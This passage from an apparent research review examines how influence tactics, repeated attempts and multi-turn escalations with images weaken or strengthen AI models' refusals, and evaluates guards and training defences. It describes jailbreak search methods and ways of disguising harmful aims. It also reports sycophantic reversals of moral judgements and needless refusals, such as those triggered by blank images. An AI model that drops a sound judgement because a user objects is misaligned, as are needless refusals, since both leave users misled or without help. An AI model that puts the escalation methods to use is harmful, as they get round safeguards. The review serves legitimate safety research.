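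No model gained significantly from the retreat. The largest rise was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the opinion requests, fell by 13.3 points. It had only 30 requests, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 33.3 to a rise of 6.7. The fall could be due to chance, but a gain as large as the earlier one is very unlikely. The evidence for GPT-5.6 sol is even weaker because it had only nine suitable requests.

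Jordan attributes the difference to what the user wants the model to produce. Two AI classifiers labelled the refused requests, and where they agreed, almost 92% of the requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. The opinion requests asked only for a judgement. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content, rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic, and sent each new version four times. The model answered 263 of them all four times.

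Luck on a second attempt can't explain this. Jordan calculated from how often the models had answered the original requests that about 29 of the 265 would have succeeded all four times if the rewriting had made no difference. The count of 263 excludes replies on which the two judges disagreed, but treating those as failures still leaves 257.

No influence tactic in Jordan's work or the Wharton experiments comes close to this effect. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a user who wanted a ready-made message and gets an explanation of how such messages work hasn't persuaded the model of anything. The test shows that refusals depend heavily on what the user asks for, which is how developers want them to work. Jordan also had no control that reworded the requests while still asking for usable content, so the new wording may have contributed to the effect.

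The kind of answer requested may also affect whether retreating from a larger request works. In a separate analysis of requests from the public test sets, door-in-the-face raised compliance by 20.5 points for explanations and judgements but lowered it by 11.7 points for usable content. These figures pool six models with one conversation per condition, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. Across all 39 requests for explanations or judgements that suited the test, the gain was only 6.4 points and could have been due to chance. Jordan concludes that a gain requires both a request of this kind and the right model.

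Results for Haiku 4.5 suggest that even knowing the model and the broad kind of request isn't enough to predict a tactic's effect. In two runs on the same 25 requests for explanations or judgements from the test sets, the retreat raised compliance by 11.2 and 12.0 points, but on the opinion requests it lowered compliance by 16.0 points. Neither rise was statistically significant. If the rises are real, though, the same tactic has opposite effects on the same model and broad kind of request.

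### What a refusal rules out

Jordan proposes that a model continues the policy stated in its last refusal, so the effect of a retreat depends on what that refusal covered. Suppose a model declines to rank every airline by safety culture because it lacks the evidence. It can still name one airline as a matter of opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write a fake customer review, it also refuses to write a shorter one, because the same objection applies.

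This reading shares much with the views it is meant to replace. It is close to the principle of commitment and consistency, with the refusal as the commitment. It would also fit the petition experiments in which door-in-the-face backfired on people. A transcript account in which the model keeps playing the same character would lead to the same prediction. Jordan adds the claim that the grounds of the refusal matter more than the name of the tactic. A researcher could use those grounds to predict the outcome before the second request.

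The evidence for this reading is mixed. A smaller request was much more likely to succeed (odds ratio 5.3) when the preceding refusal had ended with an offer that already covered it. The link disappeared once Jordan accounted for the kind of answer requested and for whether the model had actually refused the larger version. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals with some counter-offer, against 66.2% for Haiku 4.5, which might help explain why the two models differ. But in the few cases where a matching offer preceded a request for usable content, that request never succeeded. Jordan proposes inserting the same refusal with and without an offer, which would show whether the offer itself matters.

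The reading also doesn't explain the main result. A refusal to give an objective ranking doesn't cover a single opinion, whichever model wrote the refusal, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro still became much less likely to give an opinion. Jordan attributes this to a separate reaction to earlier refusals that differs between model families, but that restates the finding.

Jordan's conclusions rest only on the models' replies, not on measurements of what happened inside them. Eight of the nine models were closed, and their developers can change them without notice. None of the conversations included an image, and the opinion requests, which language models helped write, all follow one English template.

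### How much the label does predict

Other work suggests that the model and the task matter more than how a request is phrased. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured needless refusals by 16 open models on three harmless text-classification tasks. They also varied the phrasing and asked the models to answer as people of different races, religions, genders and abilities. The choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the assigned identity and the phrasing. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time.

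This supports the third view on models and tasks but not on wording. However, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used nine close paraphrases of plain instructions. Wordings of an influence tactic can differ far more and may include a whole earlier exchange.

The best evidence against the third view comes from harmless tasks. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, gave five open models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to argue only that remote work improves productivity and to argue only that remote work reduces it. Without further cues, the models usually tried to follow both. The researchers then added a short phrase before the second instruction that, for example, claimed authority, mentioned a past favour or pleaded urgency. They wrote 400 such phrases, about 30 for each of 13 strategies, and measured how often the models followed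 only the second instruction.

On average, the models did so 46.9% of the time with these phrases, compared with 26.3% when nonsense text of similar length replaced them. The five models also largely agreed on which strategies worked best, with a Kendall's W of 0.84 (0 means no agreement between rankings and 1 means identical rankings). For these models, knowing the strategy helps a good deal in predicting how well a phrase will work. The third view is therefore wrong if it means that influence labels never carry over from one model to another.

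Refusals may be a special case. Geng and colleagues chose harmless tasks partly because safety training varies unpredictably between models, and Jordan's results are consistent with that concern. Models from different developers may respond similarly to social cues but differ in what they have learned to do after refusing a request.

The ranking also differs between experiments. The table compares Geng and colleagues' order, averaged over their five models, with the order in the 2026 Wharton experiment.

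| Principle | Rank in the Wharton experiment (of 7) | Rank in Geng and colleagues (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 1 | 10 |
| Social proof | 3 | 12 |
| Reciprocity | Joint last | 1 |

The order is nearly reversed, perhaps because the two studies implemented the principles differently. For commitment, the Wharton group placed an actual earlier answer in the conversation, while Geng and colleagues only had the user mention that the model had helped before. Psychologists would expect the second version to have a weaker effect, since a claim about past help isn't a commitment the model has made. That is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it means the label is useful only once the procedure is known. Geng and colleagues also found that small changes of phrasing had a strong effect even within one strategy. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025)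 similarly found that no strategy worked best in every context when models persuaded other models.

Some apparent reversals come from how researchers measure effects. Jordan points out that commitment raised Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 26.2% to 86.1% in the Wharton experiment, but ranked fifth of the seven principles on Haiku 4.5, with a rise of 15.9 points. However, the averages for the three models imply that Haiku 4.5 already complied about 82% of the time without commitment, so its compliance could rise by no more than about 18 points. Commitment still had a large effect on Haiku 4.5, with an odds ratio above 6. The models do differ, but ranking principles by percentage points can exaggerate the differences.

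### How repeated attempts raise the success rate

There is also an explanation that needs no psychology at all. Because a model's answer to the same request can vary, a user who keeps asking may eventually succeed by chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a request succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, even though the model is no more likely to comply with any single attempt. A study that counts a ten-turn conversation as a success if any reply complies, and compares it with a single direct request, could attribute this increase to a tactic.

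Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this happens in practice. An earlier study compared 17 methods of defeating refusals, each given about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline given one attempt. On Llama 2 7B, an older open model, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 31% for the baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each with no special method but with the randomness of the replies turned up, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of requests. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

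The formula describes a single request, and requests differ. With $n$ requests that have success rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the expected share that succeeds at least once is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

An average success rate of 10% could mean that every request succeeds 10% of the time, in which case about 65% of requests would succeed at least once in ten attempts. If half the requests succeed 20% of the time and the others never do, only about 45% would. If one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the figure stays at 10% however often the user asks. Repetition helps most when success is uncertain for many requests.

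Actual refusals lie between these extremes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, at several randomness settings. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label among refusal, partial answer and compliance. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that when enough items have success rates near zero, the average success rate improves much more slowly with repeated attempts than the rate for any single item. The 65% in the example therefore applies to a borderline request, and a typical set of refused requests would give a lower figure.

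The formula also assumes separate attempts. Within one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier refusals, and Jordan's results suggest that on many models this lowers the chance that another attempt succeeds.

Adding turns can also add information. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested this with 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. After the model's first cautious reply, a simulated user either explained the purpose in later turns or only objected, rephrased the request and made small talk. The researchers measured how much of the information the user legitimately needed had appeared anywhere in the conversation, so extra attempts could raise the score in both kinds of conversation. They sampled both kinds over the same range of lengths.

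After the first reply, the share of the needed information rose by 4.6 to 19.9 points without an explanation, depending on the model, and by 23.8 to 51.0 points with one. The gain was larger with an explanation on all 14 models. Repetition therefore accounts for only part of the gain from a longer conversation. The rest comes from the user telling the model something relevant, which is hardly a psychological trick. Zheng and colleagues' result fits the third view's claim that the content of the request matters more than the pressure applied.

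Repeated attempts can't explain Jordan's main results. Every conversation contained one target request, and the judges graded only the reply to it. With $k = 1$ in every condition, the formula reduces to $p$ and predicts no difference between conditions. More attempts can also never lower the chance of at least one success, so repetition could not have produced Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from 24.7% to 1.7% or the drop after a harmless question. Repetition can't explain the Wharton commitment result either, because both conditions in that comparison had one target request. It could explain a higher success rate in a study that counts any harmful reply in a ten-turn conversation as a success. A fairer baseline for such a study is to make the direct request once in each of ten separate conversations.

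## Do refusals weaken when a conversation with images escalates?

Vision-language models give more unsafe replies at the end of a long conversation than in response to a single message, but the cause is harder to establish. In an escalation, the requests move step by step from harmless to harmful. A model might grant the last request because its earlier help commits it to continuing, or because several full answers make another one likely. It might also fail to detect where the requests are leading, in which case the earlier turns haven't weakened a refusal, because the model never identified anything to refuse.

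### More turns, more unsafe replies

SafeMT, a test set by Zhu and colleagues, presents the same harmful aims in conversations of different lengths. The researchers collected 2,000 harmful requests, each with a matching image, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash turn every request into conversations of two, four, six and eight turns, for a total of 10,000 samples. The table shows how often models gave an unsafe final reply. The top row is the unweighted average for all 17 models.

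| Model | Single message (%) | 2 turns (%) | 4 turns (%) | 6 turns (%) | 8 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 19.0 | 33.2 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 10.7 | 19.1 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 35.8 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 41.4 | 42.4 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

All 17 models did worse with eight turns than with one message. Each figure is based on one reply per conversation, so the difference can't be due to the extra attempts that a longer conversation allows.

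On average, one earlier exchange roughly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply, and six more exchanges doubled them again. These diminishing returns resemble the curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to invented persona answers, which is compatible with the view that models continue the transcript. But the final message also differs from the original request, because the conversations disguise the harmful aim, for example by presenting it as fiction or replacing a sensitive word with a picture. The disguise alone could account for some of the first doubling.

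The label "unsafe" also covers more than failed refusals. On financial, legal and health questions, a reply counts as unsafe if it doesn't say it is no substitute for professional advice. On financial advice, every model had more than 65% of its replies labeled unsafe. A missing disclaimer is a fault, but it isn't evidence that someone has talked the model out of refusing.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the earlier replies in these conversations, and the researchers edited out refusals to keep the conversations risky. The 15 open models tested wrote none of those replies. A model can therefore become less safe after a history of cooperation it took no part in. This result is consistent with both the human account and the transcript account, and only rules out the idea that a model must have really agreed earlier for its safety to weaken.

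Zhu and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Models may lose track of their safety training as a conversation goes on, continue a cooperative pattern, or miss a harmful request when the user splits it into innocent-looking parts. Most models were also more likely to give an unsafe reply when the harmful aim appeared late in the conversation. All three explanations predict this, since a late aim follows more cooperative turns and gives the model less warning.

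In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had one model play a malicious user in conversations with GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL-72B. An evaluator model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm and for progress towards the user's aim. The researchers used a search program to explore many possible conversations and kept 756 that turned unsafe. The average score rose until about turn six and then fluctuated.

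This is weak evidence for a gradual loss of caution. The evaluator scored all the replies so far, so the score tends to rise as material accumulates. The researchers also kept only conversations that ended badly, which almost guarantees an upward trend. The levelling off after turn six is no more informative, because the search stopped when it succeeded and the later turns come from the few conversations in which the model had held out longest.

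Huang and colleagues also ran the search against seven models with 60 harmful aims. It found an unsafe conversation for 52% of the aims with GPT-5 mini, 74% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 100% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These rates count an aim as achieved if any explored conversation succeeds, so they measure how well a model withstands the search, not how much a given series of turns changes its answer.

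### Stating the harmful aim last or first

Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of conversation, escalations and "context switches". Their test set, MTMCS-Bench, is built around 752 photographs, and each conversation has three user turns. In an escalation, the first question is harmless, the next is ambiguous, and the last reveals a harmful aim when read with the others. In a context switch, the user states the harmful aim immediately and then asks questions that would sound innocent on their own.

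Every unsafe conversation has a harmless counterpart that differs in the purpose of one turn. For example, two conversations might share a photograph of people near a cliff edge and the same first two questions, but one ends with a question that would help someone cause a fall, and the other with a question about safety equipment.

The table shows results for nine of the 15 models. Safety awareness is a score from 1 to 5. Recognition is the share of unsafe conversations for which the model picked the user's real aim from four descriptions, so guessing would give about 25%.

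| Model | Safety awareness, escalation | Safety awareness, aim stated first | Recognition, escalation (%) | Recognition, aim stated first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 4.00 | 82.7 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.99 | 3.76 | 79.6 | 95.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 4.50 | 77.2 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 4.50 | 74.8 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.77 | 4.22 | 60.7 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.45 | 2.85 | 62.7 | 87.8 |
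| Qwen3-VL 32B | 2.25 | 3.57 | 56.1 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.49 | 2.27 | 50.1 | 80.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 2.48 | 2.10 | 24.6 | 41.1 |

Nine of the 15 models had lower safety scores when the conversation escalated than when the user announced a harmful aim. The other six scored higher, but four of these were open models that scored poorly, below 2.5, on both kinds of conversation. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the more interesting exceptions because they scored well on both.

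Their advantage may partly come from treating all conversations as suspicious. In the harmless versions of the escalations, Opus 4.5 identified the innocent aim 77% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 was also less helpful in harmless conversations. It scored 3.45 out of 5 in the escalation set, where GPT-5.2 scored 3.82, and 2.75 in the other set, where GPT-5.2 scored 4.15.

A model loses points for helping at the end of an escalation, for refusing its harmless opening, and for refusing without a clear reason, so these scores aren't refusal rates. The judge model also used different instructions for the two kinds of conversation. A gap such as GPT-5.2's 3.40 against 4.50 shows that the model handled escalation less well, but not how often it complied.

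Some models were inconsistent in conversations that began with a harmful aim. In Liu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.2 90B refused the opening request, then answered neutral-sounding questions that served the same purpose. A strong drive for consistency should have kept them refusing. But a refusal to help with a stated aim doesn't obviously cover a factual question about a photograph unless the model connects the two. Jordan's suggestion that a refusal carries over only to requests with the same grounds for refusal would fit these cases.

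### Why images raise caution in some models and lower it in others

When Zhang and colleagues attached a blank image, most commercial models refused more harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance with harmful requests also fell from 18% to 0%, but compliance rose from 48% to 81% on the open model Pixtral 12B.

A filter run by the hosting company can't explain all of this. Zhang and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-VL 8B on their own machines without a filter, and the blank image still raised its refusals of sensitive but harmless requests by 28 to 32 points in three runs. Across three generations of one model family, the rise was 8 points, then 1, then 28, and only the last was statistically significant. The effect can therefore appear suddenly in a new version of a model.

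Refusals also depend on details unrelated to risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one. Telling the models to ignore the image reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, refusals rose from 14% to 40% when a system message mentioned an attached file that wasn't there.

The researchers could observe only the models' replies, so they could not establish why the direction differs. Safety training may have taught some models to associate attachments with risky requests, making them more likely to refuse when anything is attached. In models with little safety training on images, an attachment may instead make the input less like the text they learned to refuse. This would match the *MMAligner* finding that many unsafe image inputs fall on the wrong side of a model's refusal boundary.

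An image that carries part of the request can also make a vague question specific. Huang and colleagues took the turns with images in their 756 conversations, removed the images, kept the text and had the model reply again. The number of turns scoring 4 or 5 for harm fell from 652 to 411, and the number scoring 1 rose from 284 to 469.

Removing the images probably caused less of this drop than the figures suggest. Text that refers to a missing picture can be hard to answer, so some replies may have become harmless only because the model no longer understood the question. The original replies also came from conversations selected for being unsafe, so new replies would probably have scored lower on average even with the images. Measuring this selection effect would have required a second set of new replies with the images still attached.

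Harmful pictures do not fully explain the effect of longer conversations. Zhu and colleagues used images of random noise in some four-turn conversations. Eleven of 14 open models still gave more unsafe replies to these than to single messages with images, although the rates were lower than in conversations with relevant pictures.

Images can also make a model safer by showing it a danger. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 195 conversations in which the user means no harm but something earlier makes a later step unsafe. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board. Later, the board is empty and the user wants to prepare tomatoes on it without having said that it is clean, so the model has to recall the chicken to reply safely.

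Removing the images from these conversations made all 16 models less safe, by up to 41 percentage points. Yet 14 of the models did better with written descriptions of the images than with the images themselves. The images contained useful warnings that the models often missed. Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.2 90B seem to have made better use of images in MTMCS-Bench, where both scored higher for safety with the photograph than with a text-only version of the conversation.

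The direction of the effect therefore depends on how a model responds to attachments in general, whether the image hides an aim or reveals a danger, and how well the model can interpret the image. This fits the view that a tactic's name predicts little. A prediction about escalation would need to specify the model and the image's role as well as the order of the requests.

### Commitment or a failure to notice

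A simple model shows why a rise in compliance can't reveal its own cause. Let $q$ be the probability that a model recognises a harmful aim. It complies with probability $a$ if it recognises the aim and $b$ if it doesn't, so overall

$$P(\text{compliance}) = qa + (1-q)b.$$

Commitment would raise $a$, the rate at which the model helps when it recognises the aim. Hiding the aim would lower $q$, the rate at which the model recognises it. Suppose that with a direct request $q$ is 80%, $a$ is 10% and $b$, the rate at which the model helps when it doesn't recognise the aim, is 90%. The model then complies 26% of the time. Compliance rises to 50% if the conversation lowers $q$ to 50%, or if $q$ stays at 80% but $a$ rises to 40%.

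Liu and colleagues' recognition test gives a rough measure of $q$. Fourteen of the 15 models recognised the harmful aim less often in escalations than when the user had stated it first. The exception, InstructBLIP 7B, scored at about chance on both.

Models that recognised more of the aims also tended to behave more safely. Across the 15 models, recognition and safety awareness in escalations have a correlation of about .81. The three Claude models and GPT-5.2 account for most of this, and the correlation among the other 11 is only about .33. Qwen3-VL 32B recognised more than half of the aims but had one of the lowest safety scores. It either did not recognise the aim until asked about it, or recognised it and helped anyway.

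Liu and colleagues discarded any candidate escalation in which a single turn was openly unsafe in isolation, which makes a failure to notice the escalation especially likely. A model would probably answer the last question if it were asked alone. Foot-in-the-door predicts that earlier favours raise compliance, but here compliance should already be close to its maximum without them. The earlier turns mainly give the model a reason to refuse, so a model that answers the last question has failed to use them as evidence, and there may have been no refusal for them to weaken.

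Models also miss harmful aims in conversations they took no part in. Huang and colleagues gave several models finished conversations and asked them to judge whether the user and the assistant had broken any of a list of safety rules. GPT-4o flagged 45% of the malicious users, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47% and GPT-5 mini 61%. The models had made no commitment to help in these conversations, so commitment can't explain the misses. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage, however, because the search had selected many of the conversations for getting past GPT-4o.

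In another test, Deng and colleagues put all the user's messages and images into a single request, so the model had no earlier replies to stay consistent with. If those replies had been making models less safe, removing them should have improved safety. Average safety instead fell slightly, from 57.4% to 56.2%, even though each model had only one reply in which to make a mistake. Seven models improved and nine got worse. But the users meant no harm, so the test measures whether models notice danger, not whether they abandon a refusal.

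Deng and colleagues also changed one fact in an earlier user message while keeping the final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies identical. For example, a vehicle is too tall for a garage in one version but fits in the other. The table shows how often each model advised the user to go ahead across 60 such pairs.

| Model | Danger present (%) | Danger removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
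| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7 | 71.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2 | 84.4 |

Given the same earlier replies, the models offered very different advice depending on what the user had said. Strong models use the content of earlier turns, and a history of helpful replies doesn't force them to keep approving. Because the experiment never varied the replies, it can't show whether the replies had a smaller effect of their own.

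There is also some evidence that models sometimes help after recognising a harmful aim. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to be safer in conversations. After one version of the training, the models tended to answer during a dialogue even when they had recognised harmful intent. This observation comes from reading replies, and the paper gives no rate for it. Commitment could be the reason, or the models may have learned to favour answering over refusing.

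A direct test of commitment would compare the same final request, with the same image, after different earlier turns. SafeMT has single messages for comparison, but they are worded differently from the final requests. Huang and colleagues' 756 conversations have no single-message baseline. MTMCS-Bench comes closer because the last two questions in its context switches are identical in the harmful and harmless versions. However, Liu and colleagues score one version for safety and the other for helpfulness, so their results don't show how much the opening changed the model's willingness to answer.

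The human account, in which commitment weakens refusals, therefore remains largely untested on images. The pattern in these benchmarks fits that account, but models' failure to notice the harm explains most of it and has better direct evidence. In SafeMT, where the earlier replies are all cooperative, models may also be simply continuing the transcript. This explanation is weaker for MTMCS-Bench because almost any assistant would answer the harmless opening questions.

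### What defences changed and what they cost

If models fail mainly because they miss the user's aim, telling them the aim should help. Zhu and colleagues built a moderator for SafeMT on this principle. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to predict the user's real aim from the conversation and classify the topic. The moderator then adds the predicted aim and a matching safety rule to the instructions of the model that will reply.

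This clearly reduced unsafe replies in most of the open models, and by more than LlavaGuard, a guard model trained on single questions and answers. The result supports the explanation that models fail to notice the escalation, though the added rule may have helped regardless of the predicted aim. The two LLaVA-NeXT models hardly improved until the researchers trained them further to follow instructions. The method also caused excessive refusals, especially in the two Llama 3.2 models.

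Huang and colleagues trained a guard, LLaVAShield, that labels conversations instead of advising the model. On 330 test samples, it caught 92% of malicious users and 88% of unsafe assistants. GPT-5 mini, the best of the general models, caught 61% and 64%. Before training, the guard was a small open model that flagged almost none of either, so models can evidently learn to recognise such conversations.

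LLaVAShield raised no false alarms about users on that test set, but many of the safe conversations came from an ordinary collection of image discussions and were probably easy to tell apart from the attacks. On an outside test set of single image questions, it caught 98.7% of the unsafe inputs, but its published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe ones. A guard with that many false alarms would make a chatbot frustrating to use. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 2% for GPT-5 mini.

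Liu and colleagues tested five existing defences on Qwen3-VL 8B. Self-Exam has the model classify its own reply as harmful or harmless and replaces any reply classified as harmful with a refusal. Immune uses a second model to favour safer words as the first model generates its reply. CoT+Agg has the model reason step by step and combines several answers. DPP adds the same text to every user message. An automated search chooses this text to increase refusals of harmful requests while preserving answers to harmless ones. AdaShield puts a safety instruction before the user's message.

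| Defence | Safety, escalation | Safety, aim stated first | Helpfulness, escalation | Helpfulness, aim stated first | Recognition, aim stated first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | 2.87 | 3.59 | 3.65 | 76.2 |
| Self-Exam | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 3.62 | 75.1 |
| Immune | 2.46 | 3.53 | 3.43 | 2.77 | 82.0 |
| CoT+Agg | 2.54 | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 66.4 |
| DPP | 3.74 | 4.05 | 3.57 | 3.84 | 54.0 |
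| AdaShield | 3.49 | 3.89 | 3.49 | 3.64 | 51.3 |

DPP and AdaShield improved safety most and reduced helpfulness only slightly. But with both, the model became much worse at recognising a harmful aim the user had stated at the start. In escalations, recognition changed little (from 49.0% to 51.6% with DPP, and down to 45.9% with AdaShield). The model behaved more cautiously without understanding the user better, which is hard to explain if unsafe replies come only from a failure to notice the harmful aim. In terms of the formula, these defences seem to lower $a$ and $b$ more than they raise $q$.

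Self-Exam, which shows the model only its finished reply and not the conversation that led to it, raised the escalation score from 2.42 to 3.16. The model could apparently detect harm in some replies it had just written. This fits the idea that something about the conversation encourages cooperation, whether through commitment or continuation. It would also fit a model that detects harm only when asked to check for it.

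Training can improve a model more directly. For their 2026 paper, Zhu, Chen and colleagues had several models simulate 11,270 risky conversations with images, and added 500 refusals to single image questions. They call the collection MINT-Safe. They first trained models on the refusals, then used reinforcement learning on the conversations. For each conversation, the model produced eight sets of replies, and a judge model scored every turn for helpfulness $h_t$ and safety $s_t$. The reward for a conversation was

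$$r = \sum_t \alpha_t(0.1h_t + s_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}, \qquad U_t = \mathrm{Var}(s_t)\,e^{-\bar{s}_t},$$

with the variance and the average $\bar{s}_t$ taken over the eight attempts. A turn counts more if the model is sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe on it, and if its average safety is low. These are the borderline turns on which earlier context has the most room to change the outcome. A turn on which the model is always unsafe has no variance, so it receives no extra weight.

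On SafeMT's eight-turn conversations, the training reduced Qwen2.5-VL 7B's unsafe replies from 48.9% to 28.1%. In direct comparisons, GPT-4o rated the new replies more helpful than the original model's 63% of the time. SPA-VL, an earlier method based on single image questions, reduced unsafe replies almost as much, to 30.9%, but GPT-4o rated its replies more helpful than the original model's only 33% of the time. On a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, LLaVA-NeXT 7B refused 7.5% after the new training, versus 8.5% before it and 17.5% after SPA-VL. MINT-Safe and SafeMT aren't fully independent test sets, however, because both took harmful requests from two of the same older collections.

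The gain in helpfulness suggests that making conversations safer doesn't always require more refusals, but more than a quarter of the replies remained unsafe. Defences also transfer poorly to dangers that arise without a malicious user. Deng and colleagues tested five defences on two versions of Qwen3-VL 8B. The best result was an increase in the safety rate from 6.2% to 13.0%, and training on the VLGuard safety dataset reduced the share of helpful conversations to 0.3%. Without any of these defences, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 92.7% for safety and 94.5% for helpfulness, and GPT-6 Sol did about as well. Opus 5.5 was also the judge in that study, though its safety verdicts matched human ones about 90% of the time. Some recent models can evidently track danger across a conversation and remain useful, but Claude Sonnet 5 reached only 55.0% for safety.

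## Do vision-language models stand by what they said?

When a user escalates by asking for more of the same help, a model will comply whether it sticks to its earlier behaviour or goes along with whoever spoke last. Researchers can tell the two apart when the user contradicts the model. The model should defend its earlier answer if consistency drives it, and drop that answer if the last speaker's view counts for more. Dropping a judgement because the user disagrees is called sycophancy.

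A reversal rate doesn't measure either tendency by itself. Let $e$ stand for how strongly the image supports the first answer, $s$ for the pull of having given that answer, and $u$ for the push of the user's objection. The chance $p$ of keeping the answer is then roughly

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = e + s - u.$$

Frequent reversals show that $u$ is larger than $e + s$, but $s$ could still be substantial. In Kumaran and colleagues' text experiment, opposing advice often made Gemma give up its first answer when that answer was visible, and more than twice as often when it was hidden. No study of images has yet repeated the same objection with the model's first answer hidden, so the experiments on images mostly show whether $u$ or $e + s$ is larger.

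### Moral judgements under contradiction

In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models whether the behaviour in an image was morally wrong. The user then firmly disagreed with whatever the model had answered, without offering new evidence, and the model judged the same image again with the conversation in view. The researchers used 1,264 real-world images from Moralise and 600 synthetic ones from MM-MoralBench. They switched off random sampling, so chance variation can't explain the reversals.

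The last two columns of the table show, for Moralise, what share of each kind of first verdict the model reversed.

| Model | Reversed, Moralise (%) | Reversed, MM-MoralBench (%) | "Not wrong" changed to "wrong" (%) | "Wrong" changed to "not wrong" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 65.6 | 60.8 | 82 | 10 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 47.9 | 73.0 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 40.9 | 61.8 | 100 | 34 |
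| InternVL2.5 2B | 27.1 | 20.7 | 77 | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 27.0 | 15.8 | 95 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 25.8 | 41.3 | 20 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 23.1 | 50.5 | 32 | 10 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 18.0 | 47.8 | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 10.9 | 19.5 | 4 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 9.5 | 15.3 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 6.2 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 8.7 | 2 | 4 |

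On Moralise, the eight open models reversed 33.5% of their verdicts on average, and the five commercial models reversed 7.3%. But the direction of the reversals suggests that some of them weren't sycophancy. A model that sides with the user should reverse verdicts of morally wrong and not wrong at broadly similar rates, as Qwen-VL-Max did. Qwen2-VL 2B instead called 99.9% of the images morally wrong in the second turn, whatever it had answered in the first, and never changed its verdict when the user argued that an image showed nothing wrong. Rabby and colleagues acknowledge that its answers, like those of Qwen3-VL 2B, had collapsed into a single label.

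Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave varied answers in both turns but also moved only towards "wrong". On Moralise, six models shifted significantly that way, four shifted the other way and three showed no clear direction. Contradicting the six led them to disapprove more than to agree. If the same happened with requests, a user's objection might make such a model refuse more.

GPT-4o's low reversal rate leaves out the cases where it gave no clear verdict, which rose from 22% of the Moralise images to 45% after the user disagreed. It fully reversed only about 32 verdicts but no longer gave its initial correct answer on 264 images, so on most of those 264 it neither defended its judgement nor adopted the user's.

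Some reversals were improvements. Qwen-VL-Max abandoned 17% of its correct judgements but corrected 50% of its mistakes (a missing verdict counts as a mistake). Disagreement seems to have worked partly as a prompt to look again. InternVL3.5 38B was far less selective, abandoning 61% of its correct judgements and correcting 72% of its mistakes.

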